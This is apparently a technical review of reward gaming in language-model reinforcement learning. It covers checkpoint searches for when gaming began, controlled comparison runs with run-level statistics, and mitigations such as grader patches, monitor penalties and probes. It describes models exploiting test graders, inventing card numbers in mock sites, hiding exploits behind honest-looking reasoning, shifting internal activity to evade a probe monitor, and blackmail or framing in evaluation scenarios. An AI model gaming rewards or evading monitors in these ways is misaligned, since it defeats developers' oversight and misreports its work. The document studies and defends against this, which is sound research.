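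The habit is closely related to reward gaming. Anthropic ran a classifier over training episodes to find cases where a model recognised a constraint and argued its way around it. In the sample from Mythos 5, the commonest form, at 42% of flagged episodes, was reasoning that the tests would not check for a violation. Another 16% involved guessing what the answer key said. If training had been teaching the habit, the share of flagged episodes should have risen over each run, but it did not:

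| Model | Early in training | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Anthropic also gave a fixed test to its released models and to checkpoints of the two newest. The test had twelve simulated scenarios, each run five times, and a second model scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Models from the Claude 4 series up to Opus 4.8 mostly averaged between 4.5 and 6. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. During Opus 5's training, the average fell from 4.4 at the early checkpoint to 1.9 at the middle one and 1.7 at the late one.

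The search found one suspicious group of environments. In some tasks that used mock websites, a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable, and the models guessed passwords or invented card numbers, reasoning that nothing was real. Even there, the behaviour fell from 0.65% of episodes to 0.14% as Mythos 5 trained. Anthropic found no single root cause and does not fully understand why Mythos 5 was so much worse in the real incident.

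The flat rates are good evidence that reinforcement learning did not steadily increase the habit. They are weaker evidence about individual environments, since averaging over the whole run could hide a rise in a few of them. The rates were about as high early on as later, or higher, which suggests that the habit came from an earlier stage of training. If so, searching the reinforcement learning checkpoints would never find one without the habit. The classifier also caught only mild forms, and Anthropic considers their connection to the severe case unclear.

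Anthropic learned more by training again from a checkpoint. It had developed a few alignment environments, such as one where a legitimate obstacle makes an ordinary task impossible and the model earns reward only by accepting failure. It left these out of training for the released Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. For the later experiment, it took a checkpoint from midway through training, which averaged 5.2 on the fixed test, and continued training with a wider set of alignment environments. The resulting model averaged 2.8, while the released Mythos 5, trained from the same checkpoint, averaged 4.1. Some of the difference may be chance because the experiment compared only two branches, but it suggests that alignment environments can reduce gaming even though the source of the gaming remains unknown.

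OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports more success in tracing a different habit, its models' growing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors. The "Nerdy" personality that users could choose accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, gave higher scores to outputs with the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. Over training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, so the habit had spread beyond the condition that rewarded it. Goblins were easier to trace than biased reasoning because mentions of a word are easy to count, and because the habit was growing and concentrated in one personality.

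Exploits can grow in the same way. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI found a training run in which agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### From a date to a cause

If gaming rises between two checkpoints, its cause was present by the later one. Many things change over that interval, such as the tasks, the graders and the model's skill, and any of them could be responsible. The cause may also have been present long before the rise. In the packing example, the faulty grader rewarded early exits from the first step of training, but these reached 10% of rollouts only around step 95. A developer who read only the rollouts from steps 90 to 100 would find many early exits and might blame a task that had just entered the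 mix.

Chance also affects when gaming starts. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and found that repeats of the same recipe began gaming at different times. For each of eight recipes, they used the median onset in five repeats to predict the median in the other five. The predictions were off by 24% on average. If a repeat of the run would have started gaming a quarter earlier or later, the event just before the onset may have contributed little to it.

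Some methods try to identify the individual rollouts that taught a behaviour by comparing the update each rollout produces with the update that would strengthen the behaviour. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested several of them on a small model with a habit planted by giving extra reward, in some early rollouts, for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word. The methods picked out the steps that mattered at more than four times the chance rate, but so did ranking steps by update size alone, without considering the behaviour. Among the early steps, the methods were no better than random guessing at finding the responsible rollouts.

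Retraining did show the cause. In a closely matched earlier experiment, Nautiyal removed the rewarded rollouts and trained again, which made the habit 35, 15 and 30 percentage points less frequent across three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts, chosen at random, made no difference. Finding when the habit began is still useful, because the developer can then tell which checkpoints to branch from and which environments to change first.

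### What the comparison misses

A checkpoint can pass every test and still game its reward in a way that no test covers. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so its pre-release audits gave no warning. Saving checkpoints reduces the harm from such gaps because a developer can test the checkpoints years later for something nobody had thought of at the time. Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained Opus 5, but measured it afterwards.

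Results also depend on the setting. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and warn that a model may reason about graders in coding environments but not in ordinary chat. If OpenAI had tested for goblins only without the Nerdy prompt, it would have missed most of them. A clean result should therefore cover several kinds of task, including some unlike the training environments and some similar to them.

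If a model gets better at recognising tests as it trains, its measured gaming can fall while its propensity to game stays the same. A developer comparing two checkpoints could then mistake better test recognition for less gaming. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model says it will follow the users' preference because that is what graders will reward. Golechha and colleagues found that telling a model it was being evaluated reduced its misaligned behaviour more than telling it to behave well, though the effects were small and they tried only two models. Comparing the test results with a monitor's results on ordinary rollouts helps, as long as the monitor remains equally good at detecting gaming throughout the run.

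The search can only narrow the onset to the gap between two surviving checkpoints. If the packing run had kept only steps 50 and 120, the developer would see early exits jump from 2% to 90% and would have 70 steps of rollouts to read. Testing needs only the weights, which are a small part of a full checkpoint, so a developer can save weights often and full checkpoints less often, then resume training from the last full checkpoint before the onset.

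### Checkpoints that others can test

Anyone can repeat the search if the checkpoints are public. Golechha and colleagues put numbered checkpoints from their runs on Hugging Face, along with their environments. They chose the Olmo 3 models partly because the developers had released checkpoints from every stage of training, which let them start from a model before any later training. They tested every checkpoint for misalignment in only one of their runs. In each of the others, they tested one checkpoint, picked by hand from just after gaming peaked. Other researchers can test the rest.

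Deng and colleagues plan to publish the step-by-step records of their 325 runs, which would let others work out when gaming began without running a model. Such releases mostly involve small models or deliberately faulty environments. The o3 checkpoints are not public, and Apollo could study them only because OpenAI took part.

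## Designing the comparison run

Once the search has pointed to a faulty grader, the developer can compare two branches, like those from step 50 of the parcel-packing run, to measure how much of the gaming the grader caused. If the branches differ only in the grader, any difference in gaming comes from the patch or from chance.

### Changing one thing

Both branches need the same starting checkpoint, tasks, task order, number of steps and rollouts, and training settings, because each of these can affect gaming. Deng and colleagues found that changing the model size, number of rollouts, learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) or prompt order changed when gaming began. A developer who patches the grader and lowers the learning rate in the same run may only have delayed gaming until after the run ends.

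A patch can also change more than the exploit. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments by Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted model training. The company gave a small Llama model short writing tasks with rules such as avoiding commas, and secretly added reward for using the word "silver". In one variant, a new rule banned the letter "v", so using the secret word broke the rule. The ban encouraged the gaming. Prime Intellect attributes this to how many words contain a "v": the ban also limited how well the model could do by honest writing, which left the secret word as the easiest way to gain reward. A comparison of runs with and without such a rule would measure both changes at once.

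Changing one term of the reward is often cleaner, because the tasks stay as they were. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, did this with Qwen3.5-4B on basic Python problems. The prompt showed one test, which decided the reward, while the other tests stayed hidden. In half the runs, the researchers subtracted a penalty that grew with a detector's estimate that the model was cheating. They ran ten seeds each way and sorted the runs by how they stood after 120 steps:

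| State of the run | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Games the visible test | 7 | 2 |
| Collapsed | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 7 |

A run counted as gaming if its pass rate on the visible test exceeded its pass rate on all the tests by more than 30 percentage points, and as collapsed if it passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of problems. Without the second category, both collapsed control runs would have counted as honest, because a model that solves nothing has no gap between the two rates. Even the one control run in the last row did not pass all the tests on any problem, while the seven runs beside it solved between 23% and 45% of problems.

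Restoring the random-number state gives both branches the same task order and the same first rollouts. Once the patch changes a reward, chance events in one branch no longer match those in the other. Even repeating a run without changes does not reproduce it exactly. In *LODESTAR* (2026), a question-answering system scored 0.5343 after one training run and 0.5333 after a second with the same seed and data. Changing the seed that ordered the data moved the score about five times as much. Sharing a seed between branches is worth doing, but the developer still needs repeats with other seeds.

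### Training and testing with the exploit open or closed

After training, the developer tests both models twice, once with the old grader and once with the patched one. Under the simple learning rule used earlier, the packing branches would give these results at about step 110:

| | Tested with the old grader (exploit open) | Tested with the patched grader (exploit closed) |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained with the old grader** | 50% quit early and earn the reward; 15% solve the task | 50% quit early and earn nothing; 15% solve the task |
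| **Trained with the patched grader** | 1.3% quit early and earn the reward; 30% solve the task | 1.3% quit early and earn nothing; 30% solve the task |

Training and testing the control model with the old grader shows whether the exploit produces gaming in this set-up. If the control model rarely quit early, the patch would have had nothing to prevent, and the comparison could not show whether the patch works.

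The developer can see the effect of patching the grader without retraining by using the patched grader to score the model trained with the old one. Average reward drops from 0.65 to 0.15, a difference that had come from the exploit, and half the rollouts still quit early.

Developers will most likely test the retrained model with the patched grader, since their current tasks use it. That grader measures honest skill well, but no exploit can succeed under it, however often the model tries. If the developer had instead deleted the faulty task at step 110, the model would have kept its habit, but the test would still count zero successful exploits. Restoring the exploit in a copy of the task that is never used for training would show that the model still takes it half the time.

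The early exit is an unusually simple exploit because the model behaves the same way whichever grader it faces. A model with tools may first look for a fault in the grader and game it only if it finds one. The two columns would then differ in behaviour as well as in reward.

The loophole experiment in *Steering RL Training* included a test with the exploit open after both kinds of training. That test matters most here, but Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) left it out of *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained a small model on mathematics problems and used other language models as graders, some of which accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. In four repeat runs, they blocked one such string during both training and evaluation. Two of the runs exploited the same string as before, because the blocked string was a different one, and the other two switched to a new string.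 These runs therefore don't show whether a model would have used the blocked string if the grader had accepted it again. The switching is also a reason to test a retrained model on exploits other than the one the developer patched.

### The UK AI Security Institute's comparison

Anthropic had reported that models which learned to game its coding tasks also became misaligned in unrelated situations. Golechha and colleagues, a UK team, used a comparison run to test whether this held for openly available models. Their runs differed in whether exploits were available during training, and the team measured harmful behaviour outside coding.

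The team trained two sizes of Olmo 3 (7 billion and 32 billion weights) and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 billion and 120 billion). The tasks were competitive programming problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not solve in a single try. The team enabled three exploits. A program could quit with a success code before the tests ran, return an object that compared as equal to any answer, or add a file that changed the test report to "passed". The control runs used the same training with all three exploits disabled.

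To make discovery likely, the team told the models about the exploits in one of two ways. In the prompted setting, the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. In the document setting, the team first trained each model on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described the exploits, then left the exploits out of the prompts. The team ran two seeds per model in this setting. Both Olmo models learned to game under both seeds, but neither GPT-OSS model did under either, so the GPT-OSS runs provide no evidence about the effects of gaming.

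Two tests produced most of the misaligned behaviour. In Frame Colleague, an AI trading assistant can fabricate evidence against a human manager so that its firm will expand AI trading. In Monitor Disruption, the model can use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would detect misalignment. These are the results for the runs that gamed in the document setting:

| Model and seed | Overall misalignment score | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption |
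|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Olmo 7B has the highest scores, but the evidence that gaming caused them is weaker than for Olmo 32B. The 7B control, which had no exploits to learn from, had itself drifted slightly towards misalignment. The change since the start of training has two parts:

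gaming run − starting model = (gaming run − control run) + (control run − starting model)

Only the difference between the gaming run and the control measures the effect of the exploits. Suppose a model starts at 2%, its control ends at 5% and its gaming run ends at 12%. The gaming run ends 10 points above the starting model, but the exploits account for only 7 of those points. The other 3 come from something the two runs share, such as many updates on nothing but programming problems.

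The choice of starting model also matters. For Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, training on the documents raised the misalignment score before reinforcement learning began. Comparing later checkpoints with the public version of either model would mean counting that rise as an effect of gaming too.

If a model's scores don't change during training, comparing it with the starting model may be enough, because there is no rise for a control run to explain. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of coding tasks until both models often gamed them. Both scored close to zero on Anthropic's misalignment tests before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes failed Monitor Disruption, as it had before training.

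The difficulty of the problems weakens the UK team's control. It used the same settings as the gaming runs, but a 7B model without exploits would probably have passed the tests very rarely. It would then have learned little beyond how to format its answers, which earned a small separate reward. A model that learns less may also change less in other ways, whether or not gaming is harmful in itself. A second control on easier problems, where honest work earned about as much reward as gaming did, would help to show whether gaming itself or the amount of learning explains any difference between the runs.

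### The drift penalty and the run that stopped gaming

In the prompted setting, Golechha and colleagues also varied a penalty for drifting from the original model. They subtracted β × KL from the training objective, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They tried β values of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. Every model learned to game the reward in most of these settings, and tended to learn it faster when the penalty was weaker.

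The penalty also affected what the models wrote. At a penalty of 0.02, Olmo 32B often gamed the tests while its written reasoning described an honest attempt. With no penalty, its reasoning discussed the exploit more openly, and the team saw more misalignment. The increase in misalignment was not consistent across models, as Olmo 7B's overall score was 4.0% with no penalty and 4.3% at 0.02.

The prompted control ran only with a penalty of 0.02. A gaming run with no penalty therefore differs from its control in both the exploits and the penalty, and comparing the two can't show how much of the difference comes from the exploits. Running a control at each penalty strength would fix this. The document setting doesn't have this problem because its gaming and control runs both had a penalty of 0.

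One Olmo 32B run in the prompted setting learned to game and then stopped, although its exploits were still available. If a developer had patched the grader just before the decline, the patch would have looked like a success. This is another reason to train the control for as long as the patched run, and it makes the choice of checkpoint important. The UK team's usual rule of testing just after gaming peaks can't identify a matching checkpoint in a control run that never games. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing the training steps in advance and testing both runs at each one.

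### Why runs count and rollouts do not

Olmo 7B framed its colleague in 65% of rollouts under seed 1 and 39% under seed 2. If each figure came from 100 rollouts, sampling noise alone would typically produce a gap of about 7 points, far less than the 26 observed. In another setting, which combined the documents with the prompts, the order reversed, with 44% for seed 1 and 71% for seed 2. Running more rollouts on the same models would make each figure more precise but wouldn't shrink the difference between seeds.

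All the rollouts from one trained model share its history, including any lucky discovery early in training. With *k* runs and *n* test rollouts from each, the uncertainty in the average for a training recipe is

standard error = √(σ_run² / k + σ_rollout² / (kn))

where σ_run is the spread between runs and σ_rollout the spread between rollouts of one model. Take a spread between runs of 18 points, roughly what the first pair of Olmo results suggests, and a behaviour that appears in about half of rollouts. One run with 100 rollouts gives a standard error of 18.7 points. With 10,000 rollouts it is still 18.0. Four runs with 100 rollouts each bring it down to 9.3.

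Measuring the spread between runs is part of the experiment. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) calls runs that differ only in their seed the control condition, because they show what happens when nobody changes anything. In the paper's fine-tuning experiments, the variance between training runs was about twice the variance from sampling.

Gaming makes the problem worse because many runs either learn it almost completely or not at all. On Wong and colleagues' easier problems, where six runs in ten ended in gaming, there is a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) that a single control run games and a single run with a useless patch doesn't. Thousands of rollouts would then show a huge difference, and a statistical test that treated them as independent would make the useless patch look effective. *Steering RL Training* warns that single runs would often have been misleading in this way.

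An exact test on whole runs avoids this. Suppose three control runs all game and three patched runs don't. If the patch made no difference, the three gaming runs could equally have been any three of the six. There are 20 ways to choose three runs from six, and only one of them picks all three control runs, so the probability of this split is 1 in 20. With five runs in each branch there are 252 ways, so the probability of the same kind of split is 1 in 252.

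| Runs in each branch | Every control run games, no patched run does | As before, but one patched run games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | No evidence |
| 2 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 |
| 4 | 1 in 70 | 1 in 14 |
| 5 | 1 in 252 | 1 in 42 |

These are one-sided probabilities, which count only results that favour the patch. Three runs in each branch just reach the usual 5% threshold, and only if there are no exceptions. Five runs in each branch can still meet it with one exception. By the same method, the fall from seven gaming runs in ten to two in Jiang and colleagues' experiment has a probability of about 3.5%.

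Jose and Stastny (2026) compared whole runs in this way in *Shallow Beliefs*. Like the UK team, they trained a model to game coding tasks and used a patched copy of the environment as a control. They also tested whether documents presenting gaming as acceptable would prevent wider misalignment, but the documents made it worse. The four gaming runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Nine runs can split into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and only one puts the four highest scores in the group with the documents, so the researchers' exact test gives a p-value of 0.008 (1 in 126).

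Another remedy is to tell the model during training that gaming is allowed. Jose and Stastny found that this largely prevented the wider misalignment, but Golechha and colleagues on the UK team saw no clear benefit. The UK team tried six versions of the prompt with only one run each, so chance could have hidden an effect. The two teams also used different models and tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

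Runs that branch from the same checkpoint are not fully independent. Lyu and colleagues started 33 of their main runs from three fine-tuned models, so they also counted their results by starting checkpoint. A developer who branches every run from one checkpoint learns only what the patch does from that checkpoint, no matter how many runs there are.

A patch's cost to ordinary performance is harder to measure than a large change in gaming. To detect a true difference Δ between two branches, the number of runs needed in each is about

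n = 2(z_α + z_β)² σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this to training runs whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A difference of 5 points needs 16 runs in each branch, and a difference of 2 points needs about 99. A developer with five runs per branch might establish that a patch stops the gaming and still be unable to rule out that it costs 2 points of coding skill.

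### What a single frontier run can support

Large runs cost too much to repeat ten times, so a frontier developer may have only one changed run and one control, as in Anthropic's retraining of Mythos 5. With one run of each, the exact test can't give a p-value below 1 in 2.

One pair of runs is enough for some decisions. If the developer only has to choose which of two models to release, it can test both on many rollouts and pick the better one, whether the patch or luck made the difference. A single run can also disprove the claim that the patch is sufficient, if the patched model still games the reward. But one pair can't establish that the patch would reduce gaming in the next run.

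To get part of the missing evidence, a developer can repeat the comparison many times on a small model, estimate how often gaming appears by chance, and judge the large pair against that estimate. This assumes that the large model varies about as much as the small one. Branching from a later checkpoint may also help. A control branch from step 110 of the packing run is very likely to keep gaming, so one pair from there is more informative than a pair from step 0. But it measures how well the patch removes gaming the model has already learned, which may differ from how well it prevents gaming.

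A report on a single run can at least state its limits. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, a defensible report of gaming states the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed.

### Clean runs that never found the exploit

A run with no gaming may have had an open exploit that the model never found, or had not found yet. Prime Intellect measured how long discovery takes by asking the 1-billion-weight Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarding one word in each run:

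| Secretly rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of stories and was still rising when the run ended at step 100. If the company had stopped much earlier, it could have concluded that the model ignored this reward. With 128 rollouts per step, a word that starts at 0.16% appears about once every five steps. The starting rates for the rarest words are also uncertain, since the lowest three match 3, 2 and 1 occurrences in 640 stories.

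The difficulty of the honest task also changed how soon gaming appeared. In the writing tasks with rules, when the model had to satisfy every rule to earn the ordinary reward, it almost never succeeded, and "silver" appeared in half of the responses at step 38. When it earned partial credit for each of seven rules and could improve gradually, "silver" didn't reach half of the responses until step 77. The secret reward was the same in both cases, but a comparison run of 60 steps would have shown much less gaming in the second.

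Adding a sentence to the prompt that permitted the model to optimise for any scoring pattern had inconsistent effects. The smaller Llama model began gaming at step 51 with the sentence and at step 64 without it. A 3-billion-weight version began at step 66 without the sentence and did not game within 100 steps with it. A developer testing the sentence as a fix on the larger model would therefore have seen no gaming. Prime Intellect reports no repeats with other seeds, so small differences like these could be chance. The gap between steps 38 and 77 is less likely to be chance, because it is larger than the variation of about a quarter that Deng and colleagues found between repeats.

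Lyu and colleagues offer a way to estimate in advance whether a run is long enough for the model to find an exploit. They multiply the number of rollouts per step by the share that contain the exploit and by the probability that the grader accepts it. With 256 rollouts, an exploit in 4% of them and a 60% acceptance rate, the model earns about six rewards per step from gaming. In their main runs, the first exploits to take over had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before doing so, and no exploit that started below about two rewards per step took over within 300 steps.

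Before training, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of their 14 exploit patterns, so to test this they had to make the exploits more common by fine-tuning the model on examples. All three runs with added examples against one very vulnerable grader ended in gaming. Three matched runs without the examples showed no gaming for the full 300 steps, although the grader had the same faults. If the grader had been patched before those three runs, the patch would have seemed to prevent gaming that was not going to happen anyway.

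A control run guards against this mistake. If the control doesn't game the reward either, the developer can train both branches for longer or start both from a model that has already learned about the exploit, as the UK team did with its documents. The second option makes discovery more likely, but it also changes what the comparison tests, because the patch then has to work despite that prior knowledge.

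A model that readily games some tasks can still miss an exploit in others. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 on several sets of coding tasks, and it learned to game some of them. On one set, SWE-Fixer, a model could pass by changing the test software's settings to skip every test. Kimi never tried this, so training could not reinforce it.

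## Choosing what to change: the environment, the reward or the way the model learns

A comparison run can test almost any change to training, so the developer still has to decide what to change. To patch a grader, the developer has to know the exploit. A monitor may flag gamed rollouts before anyone has worked out how they succeed, and it may detect only one of several exploits. A developer who has only the monitor's flags can lower the reward of flagged rollouts, leave them out of the update, or let the model learn from them in a way that does not carry over to later use.

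The group of sixteen rollouts from the parcel-packing task, with four solutions, eleven failures and one early exit, shows how the options differ. Suppose a monitor flags the early exit and nothing else:

| Change | Advantage of the early exit | Effect on early exits |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.48 | More likely |
| Patch the grader | −0.58 | Less likely |
| Subtract 1 from the reward of flagged rollouts | −0.58 | Less likely |
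| Subtract 2 from the reward of flagged rollouts | −2.25 | Much less likely |
| Leave flagged rollouts out of the update | None | No direct effect |
| Say in the training prompt that quitting early is fine (inoculation prompting) | +1.48 | More likely, but ideally only with that prompt |
| Confine learning from flagged rollouts to removable parameters (GRAFT) | +1.58 | More likely until the developer deletes those parameters |

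A patch and a penalty of 1 have the same effect here, because both cut the exit's reward to 0. They differ once the monitor makes mistakes, since the patch stops every early exit from earning reward and the penalty stops only those the monitor catches. Leaving the exit out does nothing to discourage an existing habit, so it is better suited to a model that has not yet learned to game the reward than to one that has.

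### Changing the tasks

If the developer understands the exploit, closing it is usually the simplest fix. In *Steering RL Training*, doing so cut gaming from about 79% to about 0%. Wu and Tang point out that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than changing how a model learns. But a patch closes only the exploits it covers, whether a person or an automated system writes it.

The developer can also leave the exploit open and make honest solutions earn reward more often. Wu and Tang replaced their medium and hard coding problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly and never went back to overwriting the tests. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer problems, still went back to overwriting them. To separate the effect of reward from that of difficulty, Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, trying limits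 from 50 down to 10. Both models returned to gaming sooner when the limit was lower. This is good evidence that models switch to gaming because they get too little reward for honest solutions, at least in these two small models.

Wong and colleagues found that easier problems also reduced the damage in runs that still gamed the reward. Final coding ability in those runs was about 4 percentage points higher than on the hard set. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps changed little, which is evidence against the idea that easier problems only delay gaming. But a developer who wants a model to solve hard problems still has to train it on some, despite the greater risk of gaming.

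### Penalising or omitting flagged rollouts

*Steering RL Training* also compared several ways of using a monitor, with three seeds for each. When the monitor flagged a rollout, the researchers either subtracted a penalty from its reward or left it out of the update. Their perfect monitor checked each solution against the real tests, and they made less accurate versions by reversing some of its labels at random. They also tried two monitors that a developer might use in practice. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and the other was a judge, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5.

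| Change to training | Gaming after training | Coding ability |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, perfect monitor | About 0% | Better than with the loophole closed |
| Omission, perfect monitor | 0.9% | Better than with the loophole closed |
| Penalty, monitor with 90% accuracy | 15% on average, from one run in three | Worse than with the perfect monitor |
| Penalty, probe | 0% | Better than with the judge |
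| Omission, probe | One run in three gamed | Better than with the judge |
| Penalty, judge | Reduced | Clear loss |
| Omission, judge | Two runs in three gamed | Clear loss |
| Inoculation prompting | From low to almost total, depending on the run | Loss, largest with the most protective prompt |

Surprisingly, models trained with the perfect monitor solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. Wong and colleagues suggest that habits resembling gaming may hold a model back even when it has nothing to exploit, but they did not test this. The result has limited practical use, because a developer who could identify every gamed solution could probably close the exploit.

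With imperfect monitors, penalizing flagged rollouts suppressed gaming more than omitting them did, but omission harmed coding less. Gaming ended above 20% in four runs with omission and in one with a penalty. At the same monitor accuracy, omission left coding ability 2.3 points higher than penalties did (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3 points). Omission can fail badly when a monitor flags too much. In one run, the probe removed more than half of the rollouts, so the few gamed ones it missed had a large influence on each update.

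The judge caught 85% to 95% of the gaming but also flagged a lot of honest work, which probably explains the loss of coding ability. A high catch rate alone therefore doesn't make a monitor safe to train with. With only three runs per option, the difference between one gamed run and none could easily be due to chance.

### How large a penalty must be

The run that failed with the 90% accurate monitor shows how a penalty can be too small. The model earned 0.5 for an answer in the right format and another 3 for passing the tests, so a gamed solution that the monitor missed earned 3.5. The penalty was 3, which left a flagged solution with 0.5, the same as an honest failure. If the monitor catches 90% of gamed solutions, their average reward is

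0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

Gaming therefore still gets a higher reward than failing honestly. In the actual run, the monitor missed a few gamed solutions at around step 50, and training reinforced them. By about step 100, roughly 20% of rollouts were gamed, and their average reward had settled near the calculated 0.8.

More generally, let *P* be the penalty and *c* the share of gamed solutions that the monitor catches. Gaming earns 3.5 − cP on average, so it pays less than an honest failure if

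3.5 − cP < 0.5, that is, P > 3/c

| Share of gaming caught | Average reward for gaming with a penalty of 3 | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 3.00 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 3.33 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 4.29 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 6.00 |

Suppose that in a group of sixteen rollouts, ten game the task, the monitor catches nine of those, and the other six fail honestly. With a penalty of 3, the undetected rollout gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each, so training discourages the flagged rollouts no more than the honest failures. With a penalty of 4, the flagged rollouts get −0.63 each and the honest failures get +0.38. The undetected rollout still gets +3.40, but the nine flagged rollouts together outweigh it.

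The condition compares gaming only with honest failure. If honest attempts succeed with probability *q* and the monitor wrongly penalises a share *f* of them, the comparison with honest work as a whole becomes

P > 3(1 − q)/(c − f)

With a 90% accurate monitor, Wong and colleagues put the average reward at 0.8 for gaming and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. These figures follow if 35% of honest attempts succeed and the monitor wrongly penalises 10% of them. At that success rate, any penalty above 2.44 makes honest attempts more rewarding than gaming. If only 20% succeed, a penalty of 3 makes the two rewards equal, and on a problem the model never solves, the penalty must exceed 3.75. Because GRPO compares rollouts of the same task, a penalty that is large enough for the average success rate can still leave gaming with the higher reward on the hardest tasks.

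The calculation also assumes a fixed catch rate and leaves out luck. A model that by chance escapes detection several times early on may learn to game the reward even if the penalty is large enough on average. Raising the penalty gives more protection, but it also means that every false alarm does more harm.

*Countdown-Code* found that smaller penalties can work. The model must reach a target using each given number once, and it can cheat by editing the problem or its test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first learned from about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2% cheated, and reinforcement learning then raised its gaming rate above 96%. The researchers tried penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on a reward of 1. A gamed puzzle still earned more than an honest failure, which earned 0, yet gaming stayed below 20% and honest success kept improving. The largest penalty worked best. A likely reason the penalties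 worked is that the model could solve enough puzzles for honest solutions to compete with gaming.

The penalties also helped on tasks outside the training environment. Among answers that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, the share that gamed them fell from 38% to 15%. The researchers could reliably penalize cheating on these puzzles because it always involves changing a file, which a simple comparison with the original reveals. In tasks where gaming leaves no such trace, a monitor will make more mistakes.

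### What the follow-up studies changed

The group's first follow-up, the workshop paper *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), added a medical chat task. It reported that the best interventions matched the performance of a model trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in gaming.

The later conference paper by Wong and colleagues reported less encouraging results. They used ten seeds, trained for up to 400 steps, and chose monitors that a developer could build before knowing about the loophole. The probe learned from unrelated data, and the judge's instructions did not mention the loophole. When they penalised flagged rollouts, most runs still ended in gaming. Models trained with the judge ended up slightly better at coding than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe ended up slightly worse.

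Monitors with random errors did as well as these real monitors or better, even when the real ones were more accurate before training. A real monitor tends to miss the same kinds of gaming each time, and the model can learn that pattern, which random errors don't have. The catch rate in the penalty calculation can therefore fall during training.

One experiment is close to what a developer could do in a rerun. The researchers trained a probe on rollouts from three earlier runs in which the model had gamed the reward, then repeated those runs with a penalty based on the probe. The model did not game the reward in any of the three repeats, and the probe's scores remained stable. In runs with seven new seeds, the penalty still suppressed gaming, but the model's internal activity shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores. The probe worked best on the runs that had supplied its examples.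 Wong and colleagues think that repeating runs this way would take too much computing for most production training.

They also found that a stronger penalty suppressed more gaming but encouraged the model to evade the monitor. When they doubled the penalty's weight and made it proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving wrong answers. They now advise omitting rollouts that a probe flags, although penalties had looked better in 2025. Omitting rollouts that a judge flagged gave no benefit.

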